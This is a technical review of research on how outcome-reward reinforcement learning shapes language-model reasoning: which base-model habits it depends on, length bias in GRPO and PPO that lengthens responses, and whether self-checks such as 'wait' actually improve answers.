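Gandhi and colleagues changed base models' behaviours to test whether they affect what reinforcement learning achieves, which observation alone cannot show. They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires little mathematical knowledge but a lot of trial and error.

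Qwen and Llama began with similarly low scores and had the same training, 250 steps of Proximal Policy Optimization. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, with a bonus of 0.1 for correct format. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy started to climb. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the outputs of Qwen and Llama models: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen used all four much more than Llama, which hardly used them even after training. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters still used them less than a Qwen model with 3 billion, and backtracked very little, so size does not fully explain the difference.

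To find out whether the behaviours caused the difference, the researchers added them to Llama before reinforcement learning. They asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve Countdown games using specified behaviours, such as backtracking alone or all four. Then they fine-tuned the base model on 1,000 of these solutions, a step they call priming. When the examples included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen after reinforcement learning with the same reward.

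This result might have had other explanations. The examples could have taught Llama the solutions to Countdown problems, or merely encouraged it to write more before answering. Gandhi and colleagues tested both possibilities:

| What Llama saw before reinforcement learning | Result on Countdown afterwards |
|---|---|
| No examples | About 30% |
| Solutions with the four behaviours | As good as Qwen or better |
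| Only wrong solutions, with the same behaviours | As good as with correct solutions |
| Empty chains of thought | About 30–35% |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | About 30–35% |

The wrong solutions are the most informative case. Llama could not have gained much from copying their answers, but it could learn a procedure that sometimes led it to right answers, which the reward could then reinforce. The filler provided the length without the procedure, and it did not help. Qwen even stopped exploring the four behaviours after priming with empty chains of thought.

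When Llama had seen examples of all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and verification, while setting subgoals and working backwards declined. But those two persisted when the examples had paired them only with backtracking. Whether a behaviour survived therefore depended partly on which other behaviours were in the examples, so survival alone is weak evidence that a behaviour helps.

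Priming used solutions to Countdown, the same game the model would later train on. To test a broader intervention, Gandhi and colleagues made two new datasets from OpenWebMath, one from documents with the four behaviours and one from documents with almost none. They had a larger Qwen model rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one set or the other. After reinforcement learning, the Llama model that had seen the behaviours did about as well as Qwen on Countdown, while the other Llama model improved only a little.

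This is good evidence that starting habits can determine whether outcome reward works. It is less clear how closely the second experiment resembles ordinary pretraining, because the rewriting model was instructed to include the behaviours in one dataset but not the other. Countdown is also unusually favourable to backtracking, because a player who picks the wrong operations can do little except try others, whereas an algebra problem may have a direct solution.

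Qwen's responses changed again later in training. The model had been commenting on its attempts, noting that 8 × 35 is 280, "which is too high". Now it tried one combination after another until it reached the target, without commenting on them. A count of reflective words would have shown less checking, although the model was still searching and rejecting wrong results. Training on outcome reward can therefore preserve a procedure while removing the language that made it easy to recognise.

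### Ten base models

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that other models fit less neatly with the idea, suggested by the contrast between Qwen and Llama, that outcome reward cannot instil checking in a model that doesn't already do it. They applied zero RL to ten base models, using about 8,000 mathematics problems and rewarding only correct answers. To track behaviour, they had GPT-4o label responses to olympiad problems. The labels included verification, backtracking, subgoals and enumeration, which means working through the possible cases.

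The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and the changes in behaviour for eight of the models.

| Base model | Accuracy before and after | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3% → 18.6% | Stayed rare |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 22.0% | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% → 29.2% | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold |
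| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% → 49.6% | Verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 12.1% → 20.9% | Subgoals rose four- to fivefold |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 18.5% → 36.1% | Subgoals rose four- to fivefold |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3% → 55.2% | Common from the start, little change |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45.9% → 61.9% | Common from the start, little change |

Mistral-Small-24B is the best evidence for DeepSeek's view. In an example from after training, the model substitutes its first solution back into the original expression, finds that it fails and tries another possibility. Zeng and colleagues describe this as reflection emerging "from scratch". That may be too strong, since a starting rate of "nearly 0%" could include rare instances. With eight responses to each of 8,000 problems, a behaviour in 0.5% of responses would appear 320 times in one pass through the data.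 Still, a rise to half of all responses is very large, and no one had to demonstrate the behaviour first.

Kou and colleagues also tested Mistral-Small-24B and found that it almost never used "wait" before or after training. If GPT-4o's labels are roughly right, the model learned from outcome reward to check and backtrack without using that word. The results on where "wait" came from therefore do not rule out that R1-Zero developed much of its checking during training.

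In the larger Qwen models, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points while the measured behaviours hardly changed. Either the models became better at reasoning in ways the labels don't measure, or they made better use of habits they already had. Mistral-7B's score on grade-school word problems rose from 21.2% to 75.0% without the model developing the behaviours at all, even though many of its longer responses were incoherent. On some kinds of problem, then, outcome reward can raise accuracy without a prior habit of checking or an increase in it.

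### What the base model must supply

Outcome reward first requires the model to produce some correct answers. R1-Zero's training sampled 16 responses per question. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, about 15% of these groups will contain at least one correct response. If it solves the question 0.01% of the time, only about one group in 600 will contain a correct response to reinforce.

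Whether training improves a model depends partly on how hard the questions are. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on harder problems, it rarely earned a reward, and its responses became longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy and response length both declined as the training problems became easier. Correct answers can also go unrewarded if they break a strict format rule. Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed when the model was penalised for failing to put its answer in a box.

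The base model's subject knowledge also matters. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B by reinforcement learning on mathematics, which raised its average score on five benchmarks from 3.3% to 6.8%. When they first pretrained the model further on mathematical web text, reinforcement learning raised its score from 6.0% to 14.8%. They then added pretraining on questions joined to their solutions, and that version scored 0.1% before reinforcement learning and 20.7% after it. A model with a poor initial score can therefore still be a good starting point, perhaps because it has the necessary knowledge but does not yet present its answers in the expected way.

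DeepSeek put more emphasis on model size. Its early attempts at zero RL with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters failed, while those with 32, 230 and 671 billion succeeded. Guo and colleagues concluded that zero RL depends heavily on the capacity of the base model. However, their success with Qwen2-Math-7B shows that 7 billion parameters can be enough after suitable pretraining.

The choice of test may also have exaggerated the failures, because DeepSeek judged its small models mainly by AIME, which is so hard for them that it can miss large gains on easier problems. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, training raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's score from 28.4% to 78.5% on grade-school problems, but only from 0.0% to 0.6% on AIME 2024.

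Finally, the starting model must vary enough in how it approaches problems, because the reward can only reinforce approaches the model tries. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short, high-quality solutions before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model started ahead, but after reinforcement learning it was less accurate than the model trained directly from the base, and it developed less verification, backtracking and enumeration. More fine-tuning made these shortfalls worse. The result supports DeepSeek's decision to leave out worked solutions, and suggests that a base model's untidy range of approaches was an advantage.

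DeepSeek-V3-Base could already solve some competition problems, had been trained on a great deal of mathematics, and its outputs sometimes included doubts about its own work. Outcome reward depended on this preparation. Only the final stage of R1-Zero's training was therefore free of demonstrations, and its success is poor evidence that the same reward would produce reasoning in a model without that preparation.

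## Why did the responses grow longer?

DeepSeek attributes the growth in R1-Zero's responses to the model learning to give problems more thought. If longer responses reach the right answer more often, a reward for right answers will make them more common. But the way a training algorithm turns rewards into updates can also lengthen responses that don't benefit from the extra length. Growth that comes from usefulness should slow down once accuracy stops improving, while growth that comes from the algorithm could continue, particularly in wrong answers.

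### How rewarding right answers can change length

R1-Zero earned nothing for length itself, so any pressure from the reward towards longer responses had to come from their association with right answers. *Cliff* (2026), which proposes a way to credit the sound part of a failed solution, includes a simple count of this pressure. A response of *L* tokens contains *L* − 1 points at which the model went on writing and one at which it stopped, by producing a special end token. A positive advantage makes all of these choices more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If pushes towards writing on count as positive and pushes towards stopping as negative, the total for a group of *G* responses is

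$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\big[(L_i-1)-1\big]=\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_iL_i=G\,\sigma\,\big(\bar L_{\text{right}}-\bar L_{\text{wrong}}\big).$$

The first step works because a group's advantages add up to zero. σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the bracketed term is the difference in average length between the group's right and wrong responses.

In a group of eight responses with two right answers, the standard deviation of the rewards (σ) is 0.433. If the right answers average 3,000 tokens and the wrong ones 2,000, the advantages summed over all tokens come to 8 × 0.433 × 1,000, or about +3,460, so the update favours longer responses. If the lengths are reversed, it favours shorter ones just as strongly. This estimate is crude, because making one token less likely mostly makes other tokens more likely rather than making the response more likely to end. It also assumes that the algorithm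 doesn't divide by the length of the response.

Experiments with other models fit the idea that response length depends on what earns reward on the training questions. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used GSPO, a relative of GRPO, to train a Qwen model that reads images and text. Its responses shrank on a mixed set of science questions, but grew when they added mathematics problems that took more reasoning. GRPO itself can also shorten responses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with plain GRPO gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its responses shrank to almost nothing.

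### The length bias in GRPO

The original version of GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath*, divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. In March 2025 Liu and colleagues pointed out that this apparently harmless average treats long and short responses differently. With the division, a response contributes to the first update in proportion to

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t}),$$

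where |*o*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in the response. Each token's weight is therefore *A*ᵢ/|*o*ᵢ| instead of *A*ᵢ.

Suppose two wrong responses in the group of eight have 500 and 5,000 tokens, and both have an advantage of −0.58. Each token gets −0.58/500, or −0.00116, in the short response and −0.000116 in the long one, so training pushes down each token of the long one only a tenth as hard. Training therefore does little to discourage a page of repetition in a long wrong answer. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a stronger push upwards. The table gives the weights multiplied by 1,000.

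| Response | Advantage | Weight per token at 500 tokens | Weight per token at 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.73 | +3.46 | +0.35 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −1.16 | −0.12 |

The bias thus pulls in opposite directions, and its overall effect depends on how often the model succeeds. Liu, Yin and colleagues expect it to lengthen responses when accuracy is low and shorten them when accuracy is high, and they think the two effects roughly balance in GRPO. If they are right, the pressure on R1-Zero should have shifted towards brevity as the model solved more problems. Its responses kept growing throughout the run, which suggests that the bias was not the whole cause. (The training questions may have stayed harder for the model than its AIME scores suggest, though.)

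### What happened when researchers removed the bias

Liu and colleagues corrected the algorithm and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It removes the division by response length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each algorithm on MATH questions, using R1-Zero's template and a reward for correct answers only.

At first, length rose with reward under both algorithms. When the reward began to level off, responses kept getting longer under plain GRPO but stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on the test benchmarks were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was similar. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation only changes how much weight each question gets, so the division by length is the likelier reason for the difference in wrong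 answers.

Both explanations were partly right in this experiment, since the early growth did not depend on the bias but much of the later growth did. With a Llama model that had extra pretraining in mathematics, plain GRPO raised accuracy and length together, as in R1-Zero, and Dr. GRPO curbed the growth in length. A reader who saw only the plain GRPO curves could easily have concluded that the model was learning to reason at length.

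*DAPO* (2025), a project by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, found a similar problem in a model with 32 billion parameters. Very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, and averaging the loss over each response did too little to discourage them. The researchers instead gave every token in a group equal weight, which made training more stable and helped length grow in a healthier way. This change raised the AIME 2024 score by only about one point, from 41 to 42.

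Replications that used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) may have had the same bias. PPO's formula does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked did. Two of these came from early reproductions of R1-Zero, so the longer responses in those projects are not independent evidence that reasoning naturally lengthens under outcome reward.

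Removing the bias can shorten or lengthen responses, apparently depending on the algorithm. When Liu, Yin and colleagues removed it from GSPO, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses grew from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 11.8% to 14.7%. They explain that GSPO, as people commonly run it, discards more of the updates from wrong responses than from right ones. In their account, right responses then dominate the remaining updates, and the bias favours shorter answers among right responses.

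### Did R1-Zero's training have the bias?

We cannot tell from the published formulas whether the training run divided by response length. The objective in Guo and colleagues' supplement has no such division and compares the probabilities of whole responses. Liu and colleagues analysed the token-by-token version from *DeepSeekMath*, which does divide by length. But Guo and colleagues cite *DeepSeekMath* as the source of their algorithm, so their printed formula could be either an accurate description of the run or a shorthand for the older version.

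DeepSeek's settings are ambiguous too. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, the clipping limit allowed an elevenfold rise in probability. A limit that loose would seldom take effect if it applied to single tokens, but would constantly do so for whole responses, because a rise of just 0.1% in the probability of every token makes a 5,000-token response about 150 times as probable.

Liu and colleagues ran R1-Zero and its base model on 500 MATH problems and compared the average length of their responses. Correct responses grew from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and incorrect ones from 1,039 to 8,206. Both became about eight times as long, so incorrect responses remained about 1.7 times as long as correct ones. A bias that favours brevity in correct responses and length in incorrect ones would probably have raised that ratio, so the figures are some indirect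 evidence that the reward made the responses longer.

The greater length of R1-Zero's right answers is weak evidence against the bias explanation. R1-Zero solved most of the problems that the base model got wrong, so its right answers include harder problems, which tend to take more text. A model also cannot predict which of its attempts will fail, so a tendency to write at length that the bias strengthened in wrong answers could easily spread to right ones.

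R1-Zero's wrong answers are longer on average than its correct ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that hard questions produce both long responses and more mistakes, so the difference does not show that writing more made the model less accurate. The reward's effect on length depends on whether longer responses to the same question succeed more often, which averages over all questions can't show.

### The missing brake

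GRPO and PPO also differ in how they penalise a model for moving away from a reference model. PPO usually subtracts a small penalty from the reward at every token. Because these penalties accumulate, Guo and colleagues remark that PPO may implicitly penalise long responses and so keep their length from increasing. If the penalty averaged 0.0001 per token, for example, a 500-token response would lose 0.05, while a 5,000-token response would lose 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. GRPO puts the penalty in the objective instead of the reward, so it does not build up in this way.

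*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) makes the same point about PPO. The paper compensates with a reward for longer responses, which consistently produced more detailed reasoning. Without this reward, training worked in some settings but not in others.

DeepSeek's choice of GRPO may therefore have removed a restraint on length, even if its version had no bias towards long wrong answers. PPO doesn't always prevent growth, since the Qwen model that Gandhi and colleagues trained with it on Countdown also began to write much longer responses. Removing a restraint also doesn't explain why responses grew in the first place.

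### Can failure alone lengthen responses?

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that wrong answers drive responses to become longer and right answers make them shorter, regardless of the length the reasoning needs. Sometimes a longer response happens to reach the right answer, and training then reinforces it. The increase in length would therefore precede the gain in accuracy.

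To test this, they took a small model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs and trained it with PPO on four olympiad problems that it always failed. Every attempt earned a reward of −0.5, so longer responses earned no more than shorter ones. The responses still grew longer, and as they did, the loss (the quantity that training minimises) fell.

Their explanation depends on how PPO spreads the reward over a response. With the common setting λ = 0.95, the influence of the final reward shrinks by 5% with each token further back from the end. The total influence is then about 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 times the reward, however long the response is. PPO code then averages over all *T* tokens, and the loss is roughly

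$$-\frac{20R}{T},$$

where *R* is approximately the final reward. With *R* = −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for a 1,000-token response and 0.001 for a 10,000-token one. Writing more dilutes the cost of being wrong.

Fatemi and colleagues present their explanation for PPO as a rival to the account by Liu and colleagues. They say that account overlooked that a longer response has more terms in its sum as well as a larger divisor. In GRPO, the effect on each token is weaker in a longer response, even though the total weight on a response is the same at any length (5,000 × 0.000116 equals 500 × 0.00116). The PPO explanation also relies on a division by length, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear.

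The experiment is weak evidence about R1-Zero, which was trained with GRPO. When every response to a question gets the same reward, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, and only the penalty for diverging from the reference model affects training. When Fatemi and colleagues repeated the test with GRPO, responses collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens instead of growing, probably because shorter responses reduced that penalty. R1-Zero's penalty was very small, so questions that it always failed should have had little effect on length in either direction.

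For questions with both right and wrong responses, they argue that a negative advantage lengthens responses by making the end token less likely. This is correct but incomplete, because the same update also makes every other token in the response less likely. When *Cliff* includes those tokens, the direction of the length change depends on whether the right or the wrong responses are longer.

### Is the extra length useful?

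Some of the added length is probably useful reasoning. Guo and colleagues report that R1 uses fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. A model that had merely learned to pad its responses would be unlikely to vary their length so much. However, these figures are for R1, not R1-Zero, and they don't show that the hardest problems required 18,000 tokens, because a model also tends to write a lot when it can't find a solution.

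Varying the length deliberately is a better test. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained several small models with length penalties of different strengths. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base did best at a moderate length, scoring 24.7% with responses of about 6,600 tokens. Without a penalty, it scored 19.5% with responses averaging more than 12,000 tokens. But on the harder AIME 2025, its accuracy rose with length over the whole range, from 13.3% to 21.5%.

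Longer reasoning still had a benefit when accuracy on AIME 2024 declined. As responses lengthened, the model's most common answer to a question was right more often, even where the accuracy of single responses levelled off or fell. But individual responses also varied more around that answer, and eventually this lowered their accuracy by more than the improvement in the most common answer raised it. Outcome reward scores single responses, so past this point extra length should reduce the average reward.

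Further training can also make a trained model's responses much shorter with little loss of accuracy. Fatemi and colleagues took two small models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs and gave them a second round of reinforcement learning, using PPO and only eight problems that the models could sometimes solve. Average response length fell by 54% in the smaller model and 40% in the larger one. Scores on three mathematics benchmarks fell by one to three percentage points, while scores on general science questions rose. These models had learned R1's style by imitation, so the result does not show how much of R1-Zero's own text was unnecessary.

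### How much of the growth came from the reward?

The reward probably caused a meaningful part of R1-Zero's growth in length. Responses also grew under Dr. GRPO while accuracy was rising quickly, and hard problems seem to benefit from longer reasoning. Plain repetition is unlikely to explain most of the growth, because R1-Zero's accuracy improved so much and because meaningless filler did not help Llama in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. But the reward could have favoured responses that happened to be longer, even if some of the added text was not useful.

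No one can responsibly estimate what percentage of the growth came from the division by length. Results from small models are a poor guide to the size of the effect because technical settings can reverse the trend. Nohara and colleagues found that a small Qwen model's responses became shorter, and its accuracy fell, when they made 16 updates from each batch of generated responses. With one update per batch, the responses grew. DeepSeek also made 16 updates per batch, but R1-Zero's responses still grew. Separating the causes would require repeating the R1-Zero run with and without the division by length, keeping everything else the same.

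## Do the self-corrections make answers better?

R1-Zero began checking its work more often during training and also became much more accurate, but the first change may not have caused the second. A check improves an answer only if it leads the model to correct a mistake. If the check confirms what the model already had, it only adds length, and if it leads the model to abandon a correct answer, it makes the answer worse.

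### R1-Zero with and without reflection

Liu and colleagues took the MATH questions on which at least one of R1-Zero's eight responses contained self-reflection, and sampled 100 responses to each. For each question, they compared the accuracy of responses with and without self-reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate than the others.

They compared responses to the same question because pooling responses to different questions can mislead. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard one 100 times each. On the easy question it reflects in 20 responses, and 95% of those are right, compared with 90% of the rest. On the hard question it reflects in 80, and 40% of those are right, compared with 30% of the rest. Reflective responses are more accurate on both questions. Across all 200 responses, however, only 51% of the reflective ones are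 right, compared with 78% of the others, because most of the reflection happens on the hard question.

Comparing responses to the same question only partly solves the problem, because some attempts go worse than others. For example, 60 of 100 attempts might run smoothly, and 54 of those might succeed. In the other 40, the model might run into a contradiction and reconsider, and so get 12 right that it would otherwise have got wrong. The reflective responses would then be right 30% of the time and the others 90%, even though reflection had added 12 correct answers. R1-Zero's similar accuracy with and without reflection could therefore hide a real benefit. Liu and colleagues also say that reflection may have helped the model explore during training, which a test of the finished model can't detect.

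### A search for aha moments

In a much larger study, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free one car. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics. Every 50 training steps, they sampled eight responses to each test problem at each of four temperatures, which produced more than a million responses.

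A response counted as containing a "shift" if it included a cue such as "wait" or "recheck" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then materially changed its approach. Shifts occurred in 6.3% of responses and did not become more common with training.

| Model and task | Responses with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
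| Qwen 1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| All | 6.3% | 29.0% | 6.6% |

The bottom row exaggerates the contrast because Rush Hour accounts for about 70% of all the shifts, and the model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle, whether or not a shift occurred. Without Rush Hour, the shift rate is about 2.8%, and accuracy is roughly 40% without a shift and 22% with one.

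Harder problems account for much of the remaining gap. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the problem, the disadvantage of shifted responses in mathematics shrank from 18 percentage points to 8 for the small Qwen model, from 38 to 8 for the larger one and from 18 to 5 for Llama. The rest of the disadvantage could arise because changing approach does harm, or because models change approach when an attempt is already failing. On crosswords, the advantage of shifted responses was not statistically distinguishable from zero after the same correction.

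They also set a stricter test for an aha moment, with three conditions. Write *P*ᵢ(correct) for the chance that the model solves a given problem at checkpoint *i*, and *P*ᵢ(shift) for the chance that its response contains a shift. Checkpoint *k* has an aha moment on the problem if

$$P_i(\text{correct})<\delta_1\ \text{ and }\ P_i(\text{shift})<\delta_2\ \text{ for every } i<k,$$

$$P_k(\text{correct}\mid\text{shift})-P_k(\text{correct})>\delta_3.$$

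A pair of problem and checkpoint qualifies if earlier versions of the model nearly always failed on the problem and rarely changed approach, and responses with such a shift now succeed more often than responses in general. In mathematics, with the loosest thresholds and the highest temperature, only 92 of 16,000 pairs qualified for the small Qwen model. Some of these rest on a single response. In several published examples, only one response out of eight contained a shift, and it was also the only correct one.

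This definition suits a sudden breakthrough but is a poor test for a habit of checking that spreads gradually. Once shifts become common on a problem, the second condition rules out any later aha moment on that problem. The word counts from R1-Zero's training mostly suggest this kind of gradual rise.

The training was also very different from R1-Zero's. The models were far smaller, with at most 8 billion parameters, and trained for at most 1,000 steps, about a tenth as many as R1-Zero. They had already been instruction-tuned, and the mathematics prompt told them to check their results and limited them to 750 tokens, which leaves little room to start again. Accuracy in mathematics rose by only 4 to 8 points. The study is good evidence that GRPO does not reliably produce useful changes of approach in small models over short runs, but R1-Zero's late increase in "wait" came after more training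 steps than these models had.

To see whether the pattern held in stronger models, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro applied the same labels to DeepSeek-R1 and found shifts in approach in only two or three of 500 responses. However, they cut off each chain of thought at 4,096 characters before labelling it. R1 often writes more than that even on grade-school problems, so the count probably misses many shifts.

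### Reconsidering on command

In a further experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried the models again after they had answered, adding a sentence such as "Wait, something is not right, we need to reconsider." The small Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.4 points. This is closer to a causal test because the researchers, rather than the model, decided when to reconsider.

Whether such a second look pays depends on how often it repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about videos, puts this into a formula. If *a* is the accuracy of first answers, ρ the share of wrong answers that reflection fixes and δ the share of right answers that it breaks, the change in accuracy is

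$$\rho(1-a)-\delta a.$$

The counts that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro give for mathematics yield these rates:

| Model | Accuracy before and after | Wrong answers fixed (ρ) | Right answers broken (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 32.2% → 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen 7B | 55.1% → 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 8B | 44.2% → 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The small Qwen model broke right answers at about the same rate as it fixed wrong ones. Its accuracy rose because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. With the same two rates and a starting accuracy of 80%, it would have lost about 14 points. Llama's accuracy fell. Only the larger Qwen model fixed wrong answers at a clearly higher rate than it broke right ones, as a useful check should.

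The gain was larger where the model had been uncertain, as measured by how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. In mathematics, accuracy rose by 15.4 points for the most uncertain fifth of responses and by 5.8 points for the rest. But the uncertain answers were also wrong more often, and the small Qwen model's overall rates would alone give gains of about 14 and 7 points. Uncertainty also has almost no separate effect in one of the study's regressions, which controls for the problem and the first answer, although it has a strong effect in a smaller test on the final checkpoint.

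Under the formula, training can raise the reward by improving first answers, correcting more wrong answers or changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. In the video experiments of *Confident First, Reflective Second*, outcome reward turned reflection from a net loss into a net gain, while the accuracy of first answers stayed flat. Video questions are very different from competition mathematics, but the result is direct evidence that outcome reward can make reflection more useful, not just more frequent.

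### Spoiled answers and repeated checks

Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, uses the term "Oops Moments" for cases in which a model reaches a correct result, starts an unnecessary check and changes the result to a wrong one. The team noticed them while repeating zero RL on Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO algorithm. In one example, the model writes "Wait, let me double check", invents extra constraints for a graph problem and ends with the wrong answer. The examples show that outcome reward doesn't eliminate this failure, but they can't show how its harm compares with the benefit of successful corrections.

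Some self-corrections by newer models still fail to improve their answers. *AhaPro* (2026) tests eleven models on rebus puzzles, where pictures and symbols stand for a word or phrase. GPT-5.5 made 79 substantive revisions, of which 23 did not improve its solution and 13 made it worse. Doubao 2.1 Pro found a better idea but failed to keep it in about 42% of its 1,570 substantive episodes.

R1 often returns to the same ideas without settling anything. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) divided 400 of R1's chains of thought into stages. R1 typically restates the problem, reaches a first answer and then reconsiders that answer in a series of cycles. Some cycles try a new approach, but many re-examine an earlier idea, which the researchers call rumination. In one example, R1 has to count the ways to seat eight people around a table if three of them must sit together. It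 soon finds the correct answer, 720, but another method gives 240. It is still comparing the two in its thirteenth cycle, and by the twentieth it has found a third answer, 480.

To measure rumination, Marjanović and colleagues counted repeated five-word sequences. Repetition increased with problem difficulty and was somewhat higher in reasoning chains that ended in wrong answers. They also sampled 50 chains for each AIME 2024 problem and found that, on several problems, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. Sometimes R1 found the right answer but rejected it when checking, and sometimes it kept trying without ever finding a workable approach. They caution that these results are not a reason to avoid giving a model more room to reason on hard problems.

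Since R1 also learned from curated examples, its rumination is only weak evidence about R1-Zero.

### Checks before and after the first answer

The timing of a check seems to matter a good deal. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what reasoning models do after they write down a possible answer. They collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight models, including a later version of R1, and used a language model to find every candidate answer in the text. More than 90% of the reflections between one candidate and the next left the answer unchanged. In most cases, less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one.

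These later reflections used between 17% and 48% of the models' tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection would be more useful.

A gain of two or three points is much smaller than R1-Zero's improvement during training. If R1-Zero resembles these models, checking finished answers explains little of that improvement. However, the model may write thousands of tokens before its first candidate answer, and may correct itself many times along the way.

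In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied those earlier corrections by using language models to divide 1,260 responses into small steps and label how the steps relate. The reasoning models, including R1, checked intermediate steps about 19 times per response and final answers about 6 times. When a model explicitly contradicted an earlier step, the original step was correct 64% of the time and the replacement 84% of the time. The replacements contributed to a correct final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the original steps.

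These corrections helped on balance, although the models often disputed correct steps. The comparison is between two steps in the same response, so the difficulty of the question can't explain the difference. Automatic labels make the exact percentages uncertain, and the models might have recovered from some of the errors without these corrections. Still, this is some of the best evidence that self-correction helps. It helps mostly in the middle of a solution, where counting changed final answers would miss it.

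Reflective text may also be useful as training data, even if the finished model rarely corrects an answer. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on correct responses from a reasoning model, cutting the responses off after one to six candidate answers and keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Training on responses with six candidates gave about 4 points higher accuracy than training on responses with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. The researchers suggest that repeated checks show the model several routes to the same solution. However, these models learned by imitation, whereas R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning.

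### Removing the checks

Several groups have intervened directly on reflective text. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) prevents models from writing words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", and reports more efficient reasoning with acceptable performance. The result suggests that many of these interruptions are unnecessary, but it doesn't show that models can do without checking, because they can check their work in other words.

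This seems to happen in a milder version of the test. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) blocks "wait" only where the model gave it a low probability. In those places, the word tends to introduce a check that only confirms earlier work. Responses became shorter without a loss in performance. When blocking "wait" removed the opening of a check that was needed, the model could introduce the check with other words.

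Cutting off the reasoning is a stronger intervention because it removes the checks as well as the vocabulary. Kang and colleagues stopped models once they had produced a few plausible answers, which cut reasoning tokens by 24.5% and accuracy by up to 2.9%. On grade-school problems, Marjanović and colleagues roughly halved R1's output with little loss of accuracy. The last checks in a response therefore help, but often only a little for the tokens they use.

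Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, identified internal features, recurring patterns in the numbers a model computes, that make "wait" more or less likely. Altering many of these features changed the kind of reasoning that followed, for example by making the model start again, recall a fact or double-check. In these cases, the same internal state affects both the word and what the model does next, so "wait" is not merely decorative. A change in reasoning does not by itself show that the answer improves.

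### Long reasoning and majority voting

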